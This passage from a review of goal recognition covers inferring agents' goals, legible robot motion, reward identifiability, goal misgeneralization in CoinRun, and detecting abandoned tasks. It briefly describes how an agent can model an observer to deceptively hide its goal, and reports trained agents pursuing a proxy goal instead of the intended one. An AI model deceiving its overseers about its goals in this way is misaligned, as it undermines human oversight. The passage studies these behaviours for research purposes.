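| (0,0), the start | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Impossible | 0.333 |
| (2,2), the centre | 0, 0, 1 | 0.402, 0.402, 0.195 | 0.471 |
| (4,0), goal A | 0.986, 0, 0.014 | 0, 0.504, 0.496 | 0.660 |

Expected confidence is the average probability that the observer will give to the true goal. For each result, it is the sum of the goals' squared probabilities. The method uses it as the reward for looking in useful places. A sensor at the start is certain to detect the agent but provides no information about its goal. The sensor in A is the most informative of the three, and it also provides evidence of success because it records whether the agent reached A.

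The researchers tested the method in simulated grids with obstacles and three possible goals. The observer could see five cells ahead and two to either side, unless an obstacle blocked the view. The agent followed a hidden map of costs, so its routes could look inefficient. The researchers ran 50 tasks for each combination of grid size and starting distance. The table shows how often the observer gave the true goal a probability above 0.5 by the end.

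| Observer's method | 10 × 10, near | 10 × 10, far | 20 × 20, near | 20 × 20, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 24% | 18% | 28% | 12% |
| Searches for the agent, then follows it | 66% | 34% | 54% | 16% |
| Goes to the agent's most likely location | 82% | 68% | 80% | 60% |
| Plans ahead to gain confidence | 82% | 66% | 86% | 30% |

The first two methods did not use failures to see the agent as evidence. The researchers also compared updating the probabilities with and without this evidence on identical observations, and including it worked better in every setting.

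Planning ahead helped less. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* describes its planner as comparable to a simpler rule, going to the agent's most likely location, but the planner did half as well when the agent started far away in a large grid. There it looked only about four steps ahead, which was often too few to reach a point where it would see the agent. Its advantage is that it doesn't need a rule designed for grids. Every test ended with the agent at its goal, so the results don't show how well the observer would recognise a failed attempt.

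An observer can also ask the agent what it is doing, though people may answer slowly or ignore frequent questions. *Dealing with Ambiguity in Plan Recognition under Time Constraints* (Fagundes, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2014) describes a recogniser that asks only when no plan is likely enough to act on and it expects to identify the plan too late to respond. It estimates how much longer identification will take from how long it took after similar observations in the past. This could be useful in a system that reassigns tasks that are about to fail, because the system needs to identify the plan before the failure.

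### Agents that make their goals clear

A cooperative agent can reduce ambiguity by choosing actions that reveal its goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa distinguished legible motion from predictable motion in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). Motion is legible if it lets an observer infer the goal quickly and confidently, and predictable if it matches what someone who already knows the goal would expect.

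These properties can conflict. If a robot reaches straight for one of two objects that are close together, its motion is predictable but its goal stays unclear for much of the reach. If its hand curves away from the other object, the goal becomes clear sooner but the path is less predictable.

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, measure legibility with the probability that an observer would give to each goal:

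**P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V(start) − cost so far − V(here))**

Here V is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given place, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent is 0 if the agent has taken an efficient path towards G and negative if it has taken a detour. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole movement, with more weight on the early part.

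If an agent in the grid goes to C along the bottom edge, the probability that C is its goal is only 0.500 after four moves, assuming equal priors. If it alternates between right and up instead, the probability is 0.965. Both routes take eight moves, so the agent can make its goal clear without any extra moves, a choice that an agent going to A doesn't have.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested whether legible motion helps people infer a goal, using 432 participants. Some watched videos of a dot, a robot or a person approaching one of two targets, and stopped the video when they thought they knew which target it was. On a score that gave more points for earlier correct answers, legible motion averaged 6.75 and predictable motion 5.73, a small but statistically significant difference. Other participants rated how well each movement matched their expectations. Predictable motion, which took the direct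 path, was rated higher for the dot and the person but not for the robot, perhaps because people had very different ideas of how the robot would move.

Too much exaggeration can confuse observers. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers varied how far the dot could depart from an efficient path. Legibility rose at first and then levelled off. They then showed 90 people the first half of a movement. Viewers of the most exaggerated path were less confident about the target than viewers of a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was going to neither of the listed targets.

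Dragan (2015) reports in *Legible Robot Motion Planning* that legible and predictable motion improved people's trust, comfort and performance on a physical task with a robot. Clear motion can also make failure easier to recognise. If a robot has obviously been reaching for the cup on the right and its hand stops short, an observer can tell what it failed to do.

### Agents that prefer to stay ambiguous

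Dragan's thesis also applies the formula for legible motion to deception. An agent that wants to hide its goal can use the same model of the observer to choose actions that suggest another goal. The obstructive agent described earlier, which walks along the bottom edge on its way to C, can do this for four moves without lengthening its route. If it is willing to take a longer route, it can hide its goal for longer, and wcd no longer limits how long the observer has to wait.

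A designer may also change the setting to keep the agent's goal ambiguous and protect its privacy, for example when the observer is an adversary. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) includes goal privacy among the possible aims of redesign, alongside making goals clear.

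## What stays undetermined even when all behaviour is observed?

Some ambiguity about an agent's goal comes from seeing too little of its behaviour, or from a setting where agents with different goals happen to act alike. But several goals can still fit even when the observer knows the agent's whole policy, meaning what it would do in every possible state. Researchers have worked out how many goals can fit and of what kind.

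Their results concern reward functions instead of lists of candidate goals. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each state or action. It can express a goal condition, for example by giving 1 for reaching cell A and 0 for anything else, but it can also represent how much the agent prefers one outcome to another. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would rule out every other reward function.

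### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Suppose an agent can be at home, at a shop or at an office. From home it can go to the shop or the office, and from the shop it can go home or to the office. Its trip ends at the office. The agent gets a reward of 10 for arriving there and 0 for any other move. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9, which is called the discount factor and written γ (gamma).

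Going straight to the office is worth 10 from either place. A detour takes one more step, so it is worth only 9. The agent therefore always goes straight to the office.

An observer who knows this policy still can't work out the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal. The set always includes a reward of 0 everywhere, because every route is then worth 0 and every policy is optimal.

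Many other reward functions also fit the observed behaviour. A reward function fits if, in every state, the observed action is worth at least as much as each alternative. These conditions are linear inequalities, and a whole region of reward functions satisfies them. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the proof for rewards that depend only on the current state. In that case, all the actions available in a state earn the same immediate reward, so their values differ only because of the states they lead to.

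In the example, suppose the agent also gets a reward b for going from home to the shop. The route through the shop is then worth b + 9, so the agent still goes straight to the office if b is less than 1. It could dislike the shop, be indifferent to it, or like it but not enough to make the detour.

To choose from this region, Ng and Russell picked the reward that most strongly favours the observed policy over the alternatives (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). This gives a single answer, but the behaviour provides no evidence that it is the right one.

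### Moving reward from one step to another

Some changes to a reward function preserve the best behaviour in every environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to help a program learn. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this amount to the reward for moving from s to s′:

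**γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)**

A state where the trip ends must have a potential of 0. The table shows the example with a potential of 5 at the shop and 0 at home.

| Move | Original reward | Amount added | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to office | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Home to shop | 0 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Shop to office | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Shop to home | 0 | −5 | −5 |

From home, the direct route is still worth 10, and the route through the shop is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9. From the shop, the direct route is now worth 5, and the detour through home is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4. Both routes from the shop are worth 5 less than before, so the agent makes the same choices. But someone who saw only the shaped reward might think the agent wanted to visit the shop.

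Potentials never change the best behaviour because the additions cancel. The agent gains γ × Φ(s) when it arrives in state s and loses Φ(s) one step later, when discounting has reduced the loss to the same size. Over a complete trip, this leaves only minus the potential of the starting state, which is the same for every route.

Bonuses that don't cancel can change what the agent does. If it gained 4.5 on each arrival at the shop and lost nothing on leaving, its best policy would be to walk between home and the shop forever, which is worth about 23.7. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that shaping must not reward the agent for going round in a circle, and that using potentials is both necessary and sufficient to keep the best policy the same. Potentials are necessary when the designer knows nothing else about the environment. In a single known environment, some other changes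 are also harmless, such as a small bonus for visiting the shop.

### Agents that choose with noise

An agent that always takes the best action reveals what it prefers, but not how strongly. Cao and colleagues consider agents that sometimes take worse actions, and do so less often the more they would lose. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

**π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ)**

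Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing with the same policy, V(s) is the value of state s, and λ sets the amount of noise. An observer who knows λ can calculate how much better one action is than another from how often the agent takes each.

This still leaves the reward open. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can choose any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward function will then produce the observed policy:

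**f(s, a) = λ × log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v in the next state)**

The terms that contain v have the same form as potential shaping, so noisy behaviour determines the reward function except for differences of that kind. If there are n states with k actions each, the reward function has n × k numbers. The policy has only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. In the example, the observer has to infer four rewards from two independent probabilities, one for home and one for the shop.

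The immediate reward and the value of what comes later are hard to separate because each choice depends on both. An observer can separate them by watching agents with the same reward but different discount factors. For example, suppose the agent chooses as in the step-by-step model of the grid, with β = 1. When γ is 0.9, an agent at home loses 1 by going to the shop under either the original or the shaped reward, so it goes there with probability 0.27. If γ falls to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, it loses 5 under the original reward and 3 under the shaped one. It then goes to the shop with probability 0.007 or 0.047 respectively, and an observer who watches enough trips can tell which reward it has.

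Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under two discount factors or in two environments is enough to identify the reward, apart from a constant added everywhere, if the two differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains when this condition fails. The reward stays ambiguous if shaping it with one set of potentials in the first environment gives the same result as shaping it with another set in the second. When the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can also lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

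Observing the agent in a new layout helps only if the reward depends on just the state and the action, as in Cao and colleagues' model. If the reward can also depend on the next state, potential shaping leaves behaviour unchanged in every layout, so the observer needs to see the agent act under a different discount factor.

A deadline can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues (2021), whose result Cao and colleagues extend, study agents with a fixed number of steps and the same reward throughout. As the deadline approaches, the agent has fewer future steps to consider, so changes in its behaviour help the observer separate immediate from later rewards.

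The layout also affects whether behaviour identifies the reward. In the five-by-five grid, an agent that has to move every turn alternates between two sets of cells, like the black and white squares of a chessboard. Adding 1 to the reward in every black cell wouldn't affect its behaviour, because every route visits black cells on the same turns. If the agent can also wait in its starting cell, routes can differ in when they visit black cells, so the added reward can affect its behaviour. No cell is more than eight moves from the start, so by Cao and colleagues' result a deadline of nine steps is then enough to identify the reward up to a constant, provided the observer knows what each final state is worth.

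### Which ambiguities matter

An observer may not need to know the exact reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the ambiguity each kind of data leaves about the reward with the ambiguity each use of the reward can tolerate. The data are sufficient for a use if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer. For example, someone who wants a robot to find the best route in the same environment can ignore potential shaping, because it doesn't change which route is best.

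The difference between the original and shaped rewards matters when judging an interrupted trip. If the agent leaves home and breaks down at the shop, it has earned 0 under the original reward and 4.5 under the shaped one. The additions cancel only once the agent reaches the office, so we can't tell from the agent's policy whether reaching the shop was a partial success or worth nothing.

Comparisons between parts of trips would help determine the reward. Skalse and colleagues consider a judge who says which of two sequences is better and makes more mistakes when their values are close. Unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the reward for every possible move if the sequences can start and stop anywhere. If the judge compares only complete trips from the starting state, the true reward could still differ from the inferred one by potential shaping. A judge who never makes mistakes provides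 less information, because the answers show only which sequence is better, not by how much.

An ambiguity that makes no difference in one environment can matter in another. Suppose pressing a button opens a door nine times in ten and otherwise rings a bell. The agent might get a reward of 10 for the door and 0 for the bell, or 5 for the door and 45 for the bell. Both average 9 per press, so an agent that maximises its average reward would act the same way with either. If a fault makes the bell ring half the time, the averages become 5 and 25, and the agent's behaviour may depend on which rewards it has. What counts as success also differs, since the bell is worthless under the first set of rewards and the best result under the second.

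Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. A reward learned from behaviour in one environment can be wrong by any amount for actions whose outcomes have different probabilities in another. As with the button, the proof requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome.

### The coin at the end of the level

In a practical case from 2021, researchers needed a new test to tell two goals apart in the video game CoinRun. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward.

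In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on game levels where getting the coin and going as far right as possible required the same actions. Success in training therefore didn't show which goal an agent had learned. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and went to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles on the way. They seem to have achieved a goal of their own without completing the task.

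This test didn't show whether the agents were trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that agents could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on to the right. But each agent also had a separate component that estimated future reward during training, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. The agents' actions suggested that the goal was to move right, while the estimates suggested that it was to reach the wall.

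Varying the coin's position during training made agents more likely to reach it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original result and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level was enough for an agent to learn to find them anywhere.

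Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* with 50,000 test levels and compared the trained agent with a simple program that always moves right and sometimes jumps.

| Agent | Levels where it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of two possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the reward that a person selected | 71.70% |

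A program that ignores the coin still gets it in more than half the levels, because the coin is often on its path. An observer who saw only whether the agent got the coin could easily mistake these accidents for successful attempts. The standard agent did slightly better, but this may be because it had learned to avoid monsters and getting stuck.

The last two agents used a proprietary method from the researchers' company, which makes the result harder for others to check. The method explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand side and one for getting the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at an image of what each would reward. The information that settled the goal came from that person, not from the agent's behaviour. The comparison with standard training is uneven, because the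 agent with the selected reward practised for 100,000 steps with randomly placed coins.

### A bad planner with the opposite goal

Langosco and colleagues inferred that their agents were trying to go right partly because the agents were so good at it. The theorems about reward functions also assume that agents are good at getting what they want, apart from some noise. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without knowing how competent the agent is.

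They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π:

**p(R) = π**

The observer can learn the policy but can't see the reward function or the planner that turns rewards into a policy. Without an assumption about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function, because the planner could be one that produces the observed policy whatever the reward.

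A competent agent with one goal and an incompetent agent with the opposite goal can act identically. Let −R be the reward function R with every sign reversed, and let −p be the planner that treats each reward as the planner p would treat its opposite. If p always takes the best action for the reward it is given, −p always takes the worst. Applying −p to −R then gives p(R), the same policy that p produces from R.

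The table gives four explanations of an agent in the grid that walks to A and stays there.

| Planner | Reward | Did the agent succeed? |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best action | 1 for each turn in A | Yes |
| Takes the worst action | −1 for each turn in A | No, it did as badly as possible |
| Acts this way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | There was nothing to achieve |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever action the agent takes | Yes, and it could never fail |

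Watching for longer doesn't help, because all four explanations predict the same action in every state. Observing a second environment doesn't distinguish the competent agent from its opposite either, since they would act alike there too. Suppose an observer considers only those two explanations and starts out 99 per cent sure that the agent is competent. Every observation is equally likely under both, so the posterior probability stays at 99 per cent however much the agent does. If the agent ends up in A, the probability that it succeeded is also 99 per cent, and that figure comes entirely from the observer's prior belief.

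Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward, and reason as follows:

- Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the policy.
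- The last two explanations in the table add very little to the policy, so they are close to the minimum length.
- Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code, so the incompetent agent's description is about as long as the competent agent's.
- A realistic description of a person is longer, because it has to include their biases.

As an example of a bias, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic description of a person would have to specify details like this, whereas a planner that ignores the reward wouldn't need to separate biases from preferences. A preference for simplicity would therefore tend to favour explanations that nobody would accept. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting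 a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve this problem.

### Where the missing information could come from

The argument about simplicity depends on program length, which varies with the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their conclusion is false in some languages. They exclude those as unreasonable, although researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable. They also argue that realistic descriptions of people are likely to be longer, but they don't prove it.

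A small difference in program length may still matter, because a common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code. If reversing the signs took ten more bits, the incompetent agent would start out about 1,000 times less likely than the competent one. But in another programming language, the incompetent agent might have the shorter description. Small differences like this also wouldn't make up for a realistic explanation being much longer than the alternatives.

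In practice, observers assume some competence. In the cost formulas for goal recognition, they do this by requiring β to be positive, since a negative β would describe an agent that prefers the highest-cost way to reach its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational.

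An observer can have good reasons beyond the behaviour itself for an assumption about competence. Always finding the worst action takes as much skill as always finding the best, and it is hard to see why training would produce an agent that uses this skill against its own goal. A similar argument for people is that their biases were efficient in the environments where they evolved, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that this assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

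The assumption can allow for imperfect rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann say it is promising to start with a nearly rational planner and adjust it to fit an agent's systematic mistakes. More detailed models of limited planners can also help explain particular failures.

An agent's reactions don't settle whether it achieved its goal, because reactions such as smiling are also behaviour. Someone who smiled at every failure and frowned at every success would look like a person with the opposite goal.

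Evidence about how the agent makes decisions could be more informative. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds two particular cards. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. If Bob has the worse hand, she has succeeded in the first case and failed in the second.

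Alice's decision to call doesn't distinguish these explanations, but how she reached it could. If Alice were a program, an observer could check whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. The observer would have to establish what each part of the program does, since a variable named "chance of winning" might represent something else. This would be harder if Alice were human, because the observer would first have to find which activity in her brain represents her estimate.

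## How can an observer tell a finished task from a failed or abandoned one?

An agent stops working towards its goal whether it has finished the task or given up. To tell which happened, an observer has to look at what the actions achieved, and often has to know something about how agents of that kind fail.

### Goals the agent has already achieved

An observer can track which candidate goals have come true so far. *Goal Recognition through Goal Graph Analysis* (Hong, 2001) describes a program that reports a goal only once the agent has fully or partly achieved it. Lesh and Etzioni's program, by contrast, keeps every goal that the actions could still lead to. Hong wanted to explain what someone had done, for example so that a help system could suggest a quicker way, and left predicting their next actions to other methods.

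The program knows the starting state and the preconditions and effects of every action. From these it builds a Goal Graph, which has three layers for each time step:

- **Facts:** everything that is true at that moment, plus anything an action has made false.
- **Goals:** every candidate goal that has at least one of its required facts in place. The agent has fully achieved the goal if all of them are in place, and partly achieved it otherwise.
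- **Actions:** whatever the agent does at that step.

Lines in the graph join each action to the facts it requires and the facts it changes, and each goal to the facts it requires. The program follows these lines to work out which actions are relevant to each goal. An action is relevant if it makes true a fact required by the goal or by another relevant action. The program recognises a goal only if more than half of the observed actions are relevant to it. In the tests, Hong raised this threshold to more than two thirds.

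Suppose a Unix user types "cd papers" to move to the directory "papers", and then "ls" to list its files. The user has now achieved the goal of finding a file in that directory. Both commands are relevant, because the first put the user in the right place for the second. The user may have a further goal. If the next command is "rm oldpaper.tex", the program recognises the goal of deleting that file, because the user has achieved it and all three commands contributed. The program would still recognise this goal if the user had typed one unrelated command along the way, whereas Lesh and Etzioni's program would have rejected it.

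Hong tested the program on records of people carrying out 14 tasks in Unix, including the four that Lesh and Etzioni had used. About five people tried each task. The program had descriptions of 35 kinds of action and 249 kinds of goal. The table shows how many goals remained at each stage of the analysis for those four tasks and for the one task the program failed to recognise.

| Task | Fully or partly achieved | Enough relevant commands | Final list | Lesh and Etzioni's final list |
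|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a file named "core" | 15 | 15 | 4 | 155 |
| Find a ".tex" file that contains "motivating" | 26 | 6 | 1 | 37 |
| Find a machine with a low load, and check whether Etzioni is logged in to another | 14 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Compress all the large files in part of the file system | 56 | 18 | 1 | 15 |
| Find a printer that is out of paper | 9 | 0 | 0 | Not tested |

The program gets from the third column to the fourth by removing goals that another goal already covers, then keeping the ones with the most relevant commands. Some ambiguity is unavoidable. For example, the command that revealed "core" also listed three other files, so an observer can't tell from the record which of the four the user wanted.

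The program recognised 13 of the 14 tasks. The exception was the search for a printer without paper, which the user had failed to complete. It therefore recognised every goal that users achieved in this data set, but Hong doesn't prove that it always will. Someone who found a file after typing many irrelevant commands would have succeeded without passing the two-thirds test. The shorter lists also have a drawback, because Lesh and Etzioni's program can rule out goals well before the user finishes, when Hong's may not have identified any.

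An empty list is a sign of failure only if the observer is sure that the user wanted something on the list of candidates. Even then, it doesn't show what the user was trying to do. For the tests, Hong also removed every command that had produced an error message, so the program never had to identify which commands had failed.

It can also mistake an unfinished task for a finished one. In another of Hong's examples, someone takes a briefcase home from the office, puts a dictionary in it and carries it back. The program reports the goal of moving the dictionary to the office, which the person has fully achieved. It drops the goal of leaving the dictionary there, which is only partly achieved because the dictionary is still in the briefcase. If the person then takes the dictionary out, the program switches to that goal. But if they meant to take it out and forgot, the program keeps reporting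 that they achieved their goal.

### What a stop shows

Neither the Goal Graph nor Ramírez and Geffner's formula uses the fact that an agent has stopped. In the five-by-five grid, an observer using the formula watched the agent walk straight to (4,0) and assigned a probability of 0.638 to A, 0.362 to C and almost zero to B. The agent's next move, or lack of one, should help the observer tell A from C.

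Suppose, purely as an illustration, that agents always stop when they reach their goal. Suppose also that an agent that hasn't reached its goal gives up and stops in any given cell with probability q. If the agent stops at (4,0), Bayes' rule gives

**P(A | moves and stop) = 0.638 / (0.638 + 0.362 × q)**

Because the agent is standing in A, this is also the probability that it succeeded.

| Probability of giving up in a cell (q) | Probability that the agent succeeded |
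|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.972 |
| 0.2 | 0.898 |
| 0.5 | 0.779 |
| 1 | 0.638 |

A stop is evidence of success only if unfinished agents are less likely to stop than finished ones. When q is 0.05, an agent that stops has almost certainly finished, but when q is 0.5, there is more than a one in five chance that it was on its way to C and gave up. If every unfinished agent stopped in this cell, the stop would provide no evidence of success.

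A small chance of giving up in each cell adds up over a whole task. An agent going to C passes through seven cells between the start and its goal. If it gives up in each with probability 0.05, about 30 per cent of trips to C end early. An observer with records of how many similar tasks failed therefore needs to work out how likely a failure was at this point. The rate can also differ between goals, for example if agents give up more often on longer trips.

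If the agent stays in A for many turns, the observer can rule out a short pause, but not that the agent has given up, because an agent that has given up also stays put. With q at 0.05, the probability of success therefore can't rise above 0.972, however long the observer watches. The earlier step-by-step model reached 0.995 after three turns because it didn't account for giving up.

Where the agent stops also matters. If it had stopped one cell earlier, at (3,0), it would have failed whichever of the three goals it had, so the observer would be certain of the failure but still unsure whether the agent wanted A or C. The stop would not help the observer tell which, provided that agents with either goal were equally likely to give up there.

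### Agents that move on to something else

Many agents that abandon a goal start working on something else, so their later actions are also evidence of abandonment. In *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, Geib and Goldman (2003) called detecting abandoned goals an open problem that is significant for any real use of plan recognition. Their solution revises a probabilistic model of the agent. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi explain in *A Plan Optimality Monitoring Approach to Detect Commitment Abandonment* that this solution uses a plan library and estimates the probability that a series of observed actions contributes to the goal.

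An observer could base such a calculation on the pending actions in Geib and Goldman's other work. Suppose the operator of the space station always has four actions to choose from, one of which helps produce oxygen. An operator who still wants oxygen and picks at random has a 0.75 chance of choosing something else on any one turn, but only a 0.056 chance of doing so ten times in a row. If the observer initially saw a 0.1 chance that the operator had dropped the goal, ten unrelated actions would raise that chance to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056), or about 0.66.

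A long series of unrelated actions is just as likely after success as after abandonment, because an operator who has finished producing oxygen also has no further reason to work on it. To tell the two apart, the observer has to know whether the last necessary step took place. If some observations are missing, the record may not show this.

*Detecting Commitment Abandonment by Monitoring Sub-Optimal Steps during Plan Execution* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2017) presents a method that needs no plan library. It is for cases where one agent has promised another to bring something about, so the observer already knows the goal and wants to know whether the agent is still pursuing it. The observer has to see every action. The method counts a step as a deviation if it meets two conditions:

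- The estimated distance to the goal is greater after the step than before it.
- The step isn't one of the actions that the program predicted from the goal's nearest landmarks.

The second condition is needed because quick estimates of distance are often wrong. The program classifies the promise as abandoned if deviations make up more than a chosen share of the observed actions, or if an action puts the goal permanently out of reach. For example, the action might undo a fact that every plan for the goal still needs and that no available action can restore.

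In one of Pereira and colleagues' examples, a truck has promised to take a box from an airport to location L1. It loads the box, then drives to L4, L2 and finally L1. The program counts the drives to L4 and L2 as deviations. The agent waiting for the box allows none, so the program reports that the truck has abandoned its promise, although the truck has reached the right place and only has to unload. In a second example, a plane makes an unnecessary return flight before delivering two boxes. Two of its nine actions are deviations, which is within the limit of 30 per cent. With a limit of 10 per cent, the program would have reported abandonment by a plane that delivered everything it had promised. The program therefore detects a larger detour than the other agent agreed to, which may or may not mean that the task will go unfinished.

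Pereira and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of planning problems. Some plans reached the promised goal, and others ended at a different one. Precision is the share of reported abandonments that were real, and recall is the share of real abandonments that the program reported. The table shows results for five of the sets.

| Problems | Precision, no deviations allowed | Recall | Precision, 10% allowed | Recall |
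|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering packages by truck and plane | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving cars by ferry | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Flying passengers between cities | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Pushing boxes into place (Sokoban) | 83% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Collecting data by satellite | 80% | 80% | 100% | 60% |

Allowing some deviation removed the false alarms but made the program miss more of the agents that had given up. Two other sets had perfect scores at every limit. The scores are probably somewhat inflated, because Pereira and colleagues report results for each set using the distance estimate that worked best on it. The scores also rest on only ten problems per limit in each set, and the recall figures are all multiples of 20 per cent, which suggests that only about five of the ten involved abandonment.

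The tests covered only agents that switched to a different goal. An agent that stops halfway through the job never steps away from its goal, so its deviation count stays at zero and the program still treats it as committed. To detect that kind of abandonment, an observer needs a deadline or a rate of giving up, as in the grid.

### Plans that could never have worked

Some agents fail without giving up, because their plan was bad from the start. A recogniser that expects every agent to succeed can then misjudge what the agent wanted. If the agent has just made its goal impossible, no plan containing the observed actions reaches it, so Ramírez and Geffner's formula gives those actions a likelihood of 0 under that goal, and the observer immediately rules out the true goal.

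Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, avoid this by modelling agents that plan only a little way ahead. The agent in their model searches for a plan, stops searching when it has used up a limited budget, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then plans again. The budget is the number of states it can consider, which varies at random and averaged 38 in most of their tests. The search is also imperfect. The agent chooses which state s to consider next with probability

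**P(s) ∝ exp(−(c(s) + h(s)) / γ)**

where c(s) is the cost of getting to s, h(s) is a rough estimate of the remaining distance to the goal, and γ (gamma, here with a different meaning from the discount factor) sets how random the choice is.

The main example is a maze with three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors. Each key can be used only once. The agent's estimate of distance ignores doors, so a cell just beyond one door can look like good progress even if another locked door lies ahead. In one case, the agent wants a blue gem behind two doors. It picks up one key, ignores two others at the bottom of the maze, and uses its key on the first door, which leaves it with no way to open the second.

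To infer the goal, the observer's program keeps many hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan for reaching it. It gives more weight to hypotheses that predicted the agent's actions. The program extends a plan only when the agent reaches the end of it, so it doesn't have to compute a full plan for every goal in advance.

In the maze with the blue gem, the program inferred the right goal when the agent turned towards the first door, and its inference stayed the same after the key was gone. An adapted version of planning-based recognition had earlier ruled out the red gem, but it gave all three gems the same probability once the agent had failed. In a second maze, the adapted version inferred that the goal was the only gem the agent could still reach. A model in which agents know the best route but sometimes act at random inferred that the agent wanted the red gem in both mazes.

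A mistake about the goal can lead to a mistake about success. Suppose an observer thinks an agent wants a blue gem with probability 0.9 and a yellow gem with probability 0.1, and the agent can now get only the yellow one. The observer should then put the probability of success at no more than 0.1. If the observer instead moves the 0.9 to yellow because it is the only gem left, they will wrongly conclude that the agent is probably about to succeed.

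In a pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the agent's goal on ten paths, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The program's probabilities correlated with people's average judgements at 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.51 for the model with random actions.

Their larger tests, on four sets of problems with both efficient and inefficient paths, are less decisive. Three quarters of the way through a path, the program ranked the true goal first in 67 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the set. A version of the rival model that had seen the test paths in advance did better at that point, with 80 to 100 per cent, but did worse a quarter of the way through in three of the four sets. More importantly, these tests used a simpler version of the program, without a step that reintroduces discarded goals and revises hypotheses that have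 gone wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this step is necessary for highly inefficient and failed plans. The evidence that the method works on failed plans therefore comes from a handful of worked examples and the pilot study.

On paths made by five people, the simpler version ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the maze problems and 73 per cent of the problems that involved spelling words with blocks. People don't plan exactly as the model assumes, so these results are some evidence that the assumption needn't be exact.

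### Mistakes of different kinds

An agent can also carry out a good plan badly or confuse its goal with a similar one. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin et al., 2021) adds both mistakes to the model. At each step, the agent has a small probability of doing something other than what it planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It also has a small probability of temporarily replacing its goal with a scrambled version, as when someone misspells a word. It may later notice the confusion and return to the original goal.

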